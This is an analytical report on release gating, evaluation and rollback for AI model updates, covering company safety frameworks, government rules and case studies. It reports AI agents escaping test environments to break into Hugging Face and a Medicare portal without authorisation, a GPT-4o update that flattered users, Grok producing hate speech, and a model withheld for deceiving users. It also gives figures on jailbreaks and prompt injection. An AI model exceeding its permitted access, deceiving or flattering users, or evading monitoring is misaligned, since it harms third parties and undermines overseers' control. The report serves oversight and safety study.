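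Neither company lists an edited system prompt as a trigger for reassessment. OpenAI comes closer, because it would reassess a model if new uses or connections to its other systems materially increased the risk. A prompt that made a model more agreeable might not seem to increase the risk materially, even though such a change can affect every conversation.

Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind reviews the safety argument for a model before public launch if the model has reached a "critical capability level", such as being able to give serious help with a cyberattack. It extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

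### Which models get a lighter check?

Anthropic tests a model less if it seems weaker than one it has already tested. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that it ran only automated tests of whether Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. For more advanced models, it also runs tests with human experts and other participants. Anthropic still treated Haiku 5.5 as able to give that help and released it with the matching safeguards.

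Anthropic also applies conclusions about one model to another. Opus 5.5 hadn't reached the company's higher threshold for automating AI research. Sonnet 5.5 was similar or weaker on such work, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet hadn't reached it either. On an index combining many capability tests, Sonnet scored 167.93 and Opus 169.12.

This saves a lot of work and is reasonable for a threshold that both models are well below. It is riskier close to a threshold, because a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at one task. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use its predictions to design new ones. Anthropic would have missed this strength if it had relied on the overall ranking alone instead of running the test.

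Capability also doesn't reliably predict honesty or resistance to attack. Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers than the older Sonnet 5 on one set of factual questions, and more often said something false under pressure. Prompt injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases against Haiku 5.5, compared with 1.0% against the more capable Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran these behavioural tests on its smaller models, so its lighter check mainly reduces testing for catastrophic risks.

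OpenAI gives itself more freedom. Its governance framework says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model. These checks help it decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. The word "may" means OpenAI could skip them without breaking its own rules, and the framework doesn't list which tests they include.

That freedom matters because most of the changes in OpenAI's 2026 list were not new flagship models. The March update to GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, was meant to cut phrases that tease the user into asking for more. A full test for bioweapons knowledge would probably be wasted effort after such a change, but testing how the model talks to vulnerable users would still be worthwhile, since OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update of April 2025 also came from changes to an existing model.

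### Who can stop a release?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They normally tell the board afterwards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors, must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

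At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders can recommend approving a model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and a board committee oversees the process.

These reviewers have some advantages over a change advisory board. They work with the models and can spend weeks on one release, while a board might have minutes for each change. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and its leaders don't have to follow their advice.

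Outside reviewers are more independent but have no veto. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 did not meet this definition.

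The outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The board normally receives the report after the executives have approved it, so the review may finish weeks after their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. For now, a critical review could embarrass the company or influence its next release but can't be relied on to stop the current one.

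The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was stricter on paper than the new one. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a real problem, but every developer can use the same argument to justify continuing. Anthropic tries to limit this by promising to acknowledge openly when absolute risk is high, and to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its rivals. Outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's judgement of both the risk and its lead.

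OpenAI's rules leave room for judgement too. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version's clearer structure, but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and two careful people could read the same results and disagree about whether the safeguards meet that standard.

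How OpenAI staffs this work is also uncertain. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### A test that delayed a release

Astra is the clearest recent case of an evaluation changing a release schedule. Shortly before, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of it.

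| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded, after a few days of evaluations, that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra |
| 7 August | Announced the result and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
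| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI later said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks.

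The rule worked in one important respect, because an unwelcome test result delayed a major product. The case is weaker evidence that the delay was long enough. OpenAI approved the safeguards 26 days after its first concern, and it judged both the danger and the safeguards itself. It had promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in the tests, but its September announcement doesn't include their conclusions.

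The published results also show why the decision required judgement. When people used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still didn't refuse about one request in 12. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch those, including automatic filters and limits on who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

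The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different weakness. A check before release comes too late to prevent harm during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and for all evaluations in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

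OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates the share, because adding 20 units to every 100 makes monitoring a sixth of the total, and only for the monitored work.

OpenAI is also considering a gate during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that a company should have to document why it is safe to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run before doing so. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the structured arguments that industries such as aviation use to justify a risk. It was still writing the rules when the paper came out, so the gate was intended but not yet in use.

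### What do governments require?

Governments have so far put more effort into disclosure than into testing time. The main rules and agreements that affect timing are these:

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Updated report if the reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold, and a check at least every six months for the most capable models | Voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act |
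| California's SB 53 | Published report by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed; incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audit every year | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| US federal framework | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
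| White House commitments | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

The EU code deals with model updates most directly. OpenAI says that, under the code, further training that materially changes a model's abilities could require a new risk assessment and an updated report. At the six-monthly check, OpenAI won't consider an updated report necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month.

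The last exception matters more as releases speed up. If a company releases a more capable model every two months, the next one is less than a month away about half the time. Skipping the update saves the company from writing a report that will soon be out of date, but people may keep using the older model for a long time. OpenAI planned to keep o3, a model from April 2025, in ChatGPT until August 2026.

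California's law covers "substantially modified" models as well as new ones, so it applies to some updates. Further training that gave a model new abilities might qualify, while a small change of tone probably wouldn't. The developer makes that judgement first, and a regulator may never hear of a change the developer considers minor.

The New York and Illinois laws will put more pressure on developers after a release than before it. Having to report a serious incident within three days gives developers a reason to monitor their models closely, and an annual audit gives them a reason to keep good records. Neither requirement gives testers more time with a particular model. The Illinois audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), are the first that a US state has required of large frontier developers.

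The federal framework comes closest to a fixed testing period, because it offers the government up to 30 days with a model before release. That is a maximum, so a single day would also satisfy it. The June 2026 order that created the framework disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result in October as a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

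Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

Frequent policy changes also make it harder for an auditor to check a company against its own policy. Anthropic introduced the third edition of its policy on 24 February 2026 and revised it four times by 8 July, about once every five weeks. Frequent revision lets the company correct its mistakes, but an auditor has to work out which version applied to each release.

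### Should developers have to wait before using a stronger model?

Some developers want laws that would slow them down. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

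The wait would apply to a model's use inside the company, which ordinary release rules often don't cover. A company could finish a model, keep it from the public and immediately use it to work on its successor. If the model had a hidden flaw or was deliberately misleading its developers, the successor could inherit the problem before anyone had tested for it.

A fixed wait slows progress proportionally more when development is fast. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build, and no useful work on the next one can happen during the wait. A wait of two to three months would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months, slowing progress by 25–33%. If AI cut the building time to two months, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four or five months, slowing progress by 50–60%. Even if building took almost no time, a company could complete at most about four to six generations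 a year.

In practice the slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the older model. That makes the rule less disruptive, but also means it wouldn't stop their work completely.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to control. This is a fair worry about the risk assessments and resident evaluators, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. It is less convincing about the wait, because the company with the strongest model would have to wait first, giving its rivals time to catch up.

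Amodei's proposal addresses competition only among companies that the law covers. Competition from other companies is a harder problem, because a US law would not bind a developer in another country. Anthropic argues in its own policy that careful developers lose influence if they stop while others continue.

"Much stronger" would also be hard to define. A company could build five slightly stronger models in a row and never trigger the wait, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had gone through the wait. Regulators would need a measure of capability that developers couldn't easily manipulate, and tests can stop being useful, as ExploitBench did with Astra.

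Others might think 60 to 90 days is too short. It is at least twice as long as OpenAI took to approve Astra's safeguards after its first concern, but the GPT-4 tester's account suggests some dangers take two months to find. If a danger takes 60 days to find on average, testers would find it within 60 days about 63% of the time and within 90 days about 78% of the time.

Those chances depend on people testing throughout the period. At Amazon, changes used to wait almost 14 days without anyone examining them, and a model could also sit unused for 90 days without anyone testing it. The wait would be most useful when combined with the outside testing that Amodei's plan also includes.

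Many supporters of slowing down want only limited measures. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. One signer, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI backed stronger public institutions to test models before deployment and promised its own proposals on pacing "soon".

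## Which bad releases can be undone, and which cannot?

A rollback stops a bad release from doing more harm, but it doesn't repair the harm already done. A rollback is enough for most outages, because people notice them at once and the damage mostly ends when the service returns. It helps much less if a fault stays hidden for weeks, if a release leaks private data, or if people have already acted on an AI model's output. The case for frequent release relies heavily on fast recovery, so it is weaker for these failures.

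The best accounts of recent failures come from the companies responsible. These accounts are incomplete because a company chooses what to disclose and rarely measures the harm to other people. But outsiders usually have no other way to learn what changed and which checks the change had passed.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. One part, the sensor, runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. For new sensor code, CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests, then releases the code to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

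CrowdStrike used a quicker release process for small content files, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, because attackers change their methods often. An automatic validator checked each file, and the company then sent it out without a staged rollout.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty content file. It affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, at 05:27.

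CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a counting error. In February the company had introduced a new type of content with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor never tried to read the missing value. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the content that CrowdStrike released in March and April. The July file required a comparison in that field, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The validator let the file through because it had also been written for a sensor that supplied 21 values.

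An update therefore caused the crash, but the underlying fault had been in the sensor for almost five months. The sensor code had gone through the slow release route, but the extra tests and staged rollout missed the fault because nothing yet used the 21st field. Running the same 12 tests for longer wouldn't have helped, but adding one with a real value in that field would have.

A staged rollout of the July file would also have prevented most of the damage, because a crashing computer is easy to notice. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The delay would probably have done little harm, since the file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for content files and given customers more control over when they receive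 them.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had. The sensor loads early in Windows startup, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to be back online. Recovery took 78 minutes if measured until CrowdStrike withdrew the file, but about ten days if measured until nearly all the customers' computers worked again.

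CrowdStrike's figures also count computers rather than the people affected. An airline can rebook a passenger, but if a hospital loses access to its records during an emergency, restoring them the next day may be too late to help the patient.

### What did OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o measure?

The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, was harder to catch than a crash because it looked like an improvement by OpenAI's measures. The company had combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Like the conflicting changes at Uber, they may have been harmful only in combination.

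OpenAI's usual trial on a small number of users relied on their approval. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the trial measured much the same thing the new reward had encouraged, and a more flattering model could have scored better. A larger trial with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident in the result.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because the numbers were good, despite a few testers' unease. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision and has promised to block releases over such concerns, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine,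 so it is unclear how many good updates the new rule would delay.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. The edit only partly fixed the problem, but it worked faster than the full rollback, which took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

Nobody knows how much harm remained after the rollback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, though many may not have used the updated model during those few days. If 100 million did, and the update led one in 100,000 of them to do something seriously harmful, such as stopping a medicine they needed, that would be 1,000 people. The rollback would have protected others from the same advice, but only after those 1,000 had acted on it.

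### Three changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. Changes to its instructions caused it to go wrong at least three times in 2025.

In February, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the prompt, and xAI removed the instruction after they pointed it out. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin of xAI said this showed that "the system is working as it should". But the public was reviewing the change after it had gone live, when a colleague could have reviewed it beforehand.

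At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. This time xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but someone had got round it, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI took more than a day to explain what had happened. It promised further checks and began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

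The worst failure followed on 7 July, when a change to other code restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The statement identifies the lines responsible but not the checks the code change had passed. Reviewing prompt edits may have given little protection, since these instructions returned through a change elsewhere.

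xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find out which instructions were causing it. It could have switched Grok off as soon as it noticed, because stopping the harm didn't require knowing the cause. People would have lost a chatbot for a few hours, which is a small cost compared with spreading more hate speech. Even then, deleting the replies would not have removed the screenshots or changed what people had already read.

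### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of changes that made its models give worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the company's programming tool in March and April 2026.

| Change | Went live | Fixed or reversed | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
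| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix began on 4 September | 30 days or more |
| A wrong setting corrupted some output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| New code for choosing words exposed a compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 days |
| Claude Code thought less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
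| New system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Changes made by Anthropic caused all six problems, but none involved new model weights. Anthropic deliberately reduced the model's thinking after tests showed slightly worse answers but much shorter waits, and it reversed the change when users said they preferred better answers.

Several of these changes had passed many checks. The one that discarded Claude's reasoning got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance.

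In 2025 Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but that works poorly when a fault is rare or subtle. The server error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and those requests still got answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are normally poor, and a fault raises that to 5.4%. Testers would have to grade about 48,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If the fault raised the share to 25%, they would need about 50 answers from each.

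The server error also got worse after release. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A small trial on 5 August could not have revealed this later increase.

Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Weakening those rules to find bugs faster would leave people's privacy less protected.

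Most of the harm was probably reversible. People lost time and received bad code, which they could often correct. In 2026 Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits, which partly made up for a bug that it thinks used up their allowances too quickly. But a programmer who put faulty code into a live service could have harmed people who had never used Claude.

### A breach without a release

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation, like the break-in at Hugging Face, so there was no release to roll back.

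The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
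| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, personal information or passwords. That suggests the direct harm was limited. But OpenAI could not have known this in June, because it hadn't noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent the email.

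The four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email are harder to excuse than the initial delay. OpenAI said it had wanted to gather more facts, but it now accepts that it should have shared partial information sooner. During those weeks, the agency didn't know about a flaw that other attackers could have used.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and uses stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff. If that is right, OpenAI could have responded within hours with that monitoring in place. Searching old records instead is slow and expensive. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past activity and had notified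 more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

### What remains after the old version returns?

These failures differed in how quickly someone noticed, how far they spread and how much of the harm anyone could reverse.

| Failure | Time before the company recognised it | Spread | Harm a rollback could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's file | At most 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | Computers already down, services already missed |
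| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | Potentially many millions of people | Decisions people made on its advice |
| Grok in July 2025 | Less than a day | Public posts on X | What people had read or copied |
| Anthropic's server error | Several weeks | Up to 16% of one model's requests in an hour | Lost time, and faulty code already in use |
| Medicare breach | Up to 54 days | One portal, though OpenAI's agents also entered other sites | Non-public data already copied |

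Staged rollouts work best when problems show up before the next group of users receives the release. If a failure is hidden, it can begin in a small trial and spread later, because the developer sees no reason to stop the rollout. Even a visible failure can do a lot of harm if it reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

Deception is especially hard to catch through user complaints, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. Smalley and Greig report that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users deliberately. That decision protected people better than releasing the model and watching for complaints would have.

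A developer can't recall published weights. It can take the file off its own website, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it, and anyone with the old weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Releasing the weights in stages offers little protection, since a single recipient can pass them on to everyone else. The developer could instead offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, so that it could still withdraw the model during that time.

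Publishing weights also has benefits. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff used open models to investigate. A developer should therefore weigh these benefits against the harm people could do with the weights, and should not count on being able to withdraw them later.

Dangerous information is just as hard to take back. Suppose a model gives someone instructions for making a biological weapon. The developer can block the next request and close the account, but that person still has the instructions. Any attack might come months later, so the developer may see no sign of harm during the rollout.

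A small trial is also likely to miss the people who would misuse the information, because they are rare. If there are 50 of them among 100 million users, a trial with a random 1% of users has about a 60% chance of including none. The developer could then release the model to everyone without having learned anything about the most important danger.

An intrusion is partly reversible. OpenAI (2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. That stopped OpenAI from using the model in another test, but it could not make stolen information secret again or repair Hugging Face's systems. The victim can replace its passwords, rebuild its servers and look for any way back in that the intruder left, but only once it knows about the break-in. Telling the victim quickly may therefore matter more than shutting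 down the model.

### When does fast recovery limit harm?

A short recovery time limits harm only if the harm builds up while the fault is live. The harm from one failure can be written as

H = A + r(D + R),

where A is the harm that happens at once or can't be stopped, r is the harm done per hour while the fault is live, D is the number of hours until someone notices, and R is the number of hours from then until the team stops the harm. If A is zero and r has a known maximum, then a short D and a short R together put a ceiling on the harm. If A is large, they don't.

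The table uses invented costs to show what happens when a team cuts R from 24 hours to one.

| Failure | Immediate harm (A) | Harm per hour (r) | Hours until noticed (D) | Total if R = 24 | Total if R = 1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious outage | $0 | $1,000 | 0 | $24,000 | $1,000 | 96% |
| Outage with a data leak | $50,000 | $1,000 | 0 | $74,000 | $51,000 | 31% |
| Hidden fault | $0 | $100 | 720 | $74,400 | $72,100 | 3% |
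| Data leak alone | $100,000 | $0 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0% |

The team should work on noticing the hidden fault sooner. Noticing it in three days instead of 30 would reduce the harm by 87%, even if the repair still took 24 hours. For the data leak, only preventing it or limiting how many people it affects would help.

This is why a team that fails more often but recovers faster, like the one with six one-hour outages a month, can do less harm through outages but more through data leaks.

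DORA's failed deployment recovery time doesn't separate these cases. It leaves out A and r, and if a team starts the clock when it notices a problem, the metric also leaves out D. Such a team could take a month to discover a fault, fix it in an hour and report a recovery time of one hour. Faults that nobody discovers don't enter the average, so a team with poor monitoring can look better than one that finds its mistakes.

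The measure also doesn't count incidents like the Medicare breach, because no deployment failed. An AI developer could have an excellent record of recovering from bad releases even if its unreleased models were breaking into other people's computers.

Delaying a release can also cause irreversible harm, so the risk of such harm isn't always a reason to wait. If a security patch arrives a week late, an attacker may copy private data that no later patch can recover. If OpenAI had spent another week testing its emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, more people would have received bad advice. A developer therefore needs to weigh the harm a delay could cause against the harm the release could cause. Releasing quickly will often be safer for a small repair to a system that is already doing harm. The case for waiting is much stronger for the first release of a model with a dangerous new ability,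 because the old version is usually still available and much of the possible harm can't be undone.

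## How could evaluations be fitted to frequent model updates?

AI developers could run broad automatic tests on every update, save long reviews for the riskiest updates, and do their deepest testing on a fixed schedule instead of before each release. Software teams already do something similar, but it is harder with models because a small amount of training can change behaviour widely and old tests soon stop finding new faults. The evidence for the separate parts of this system is stronger than the evidence for combining them.

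### Is a small update a small risk?

Training a model further on one subject can change how it behaves on others, whereas programmers who change a shop's delivery charges can usually expect the login page to stay as it was. In 2025 researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write code with security holes. It then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the wider effect largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Both updates used the same number of training examples, so an engineer couldn't have told them apart by that number alone.

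In that paper's experiments, narrow training produced broad misalignment at a rate of 27.7%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the problem worse.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied. Differences in answer length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. This offers developers little reassurance, because if details as minor as answer length can decide how training turns out, it is hard to judge an update's risk from its size or purpose.

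These experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they don't show how often ordinary updates go wrong. But an update can go wrong even when each change in it looked beneficial, as happened with the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Developers should measure what each update changes, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends, and not only whether the new model passes. Suppose a model can give up to 6% harmful answers and still pass, and an update raises its rate from 2% to 5%. The model would still pass, even though its rate of harmful answers had unexpectedly more than doubled.

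The test also has to cover many topics. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage from narrow training as broad but uneven across test questions. If an update does harm on 10% of topics, a test of eight random topics has a 43% chance of missing all the affected ones. With 50 topics, the chance is 0.5%.

Small updates make faults easier to trace, but each one needs its own broad test, so larger batches make more sense when those tests take a lot of work. A developer can compromise by running a quick test on each adjustment and a thorough test on the combination.

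### Do old tests work on new models?

Software teams rely on regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. AI developers need them too, because newer models are not reliably safer than the ones they replace. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models. Misbehaviour fell in five pairs and rose in four. The clearest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. Several of the other changes could have been due to chance.

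*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), by contrast, found that more recent models tended to be safer among the 72 it tested. Both results can be right, because models may improve over several years even if a particular update makes one worse. A company has to decide about that update.

An average can also hide a decline in safety. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, attacks on newer GPT models succeeded 4% less often with text alone but 18% more often with images added. A developer that tested only text would have concluded that the model had become safer.

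Regression tests work less well for models than for ordinary software because attacks go out of date. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. These figures are rough because each model had only three runs. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4–7.9% of the time. A developer that replayed its Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen nearly all of them fail, even though new attacks succeeded more often than before.

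Developers therefore need to search for new attacks as well as repeat old ones. In *CART* (2026), one model writes a test, a second answers it and a third judges the answer. The system uses each result to help choose the next test. This method found more failures than replaying a fixed set of tests, for every model where the two could be compared. The system also saves past failures so developers can retest them after an update.

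Searches of this kind are good at finding faults but poor at comparing versions, because a search may find more faults in one version by chance. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by giving every search the same query limit and the same rules for covering different kinds of harm. A developer could also run every new attack on the old version.

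Agents need tests that cover long exchanges. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that even well-aligned models can drift into unsafe actions during them, which a test of single answers would miss.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a regression test developed at OpenAI that uses real conversations instead of invented ones. They took a random sample of conversations with the current model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, they graded real conversations in the same way to check their forecasts.

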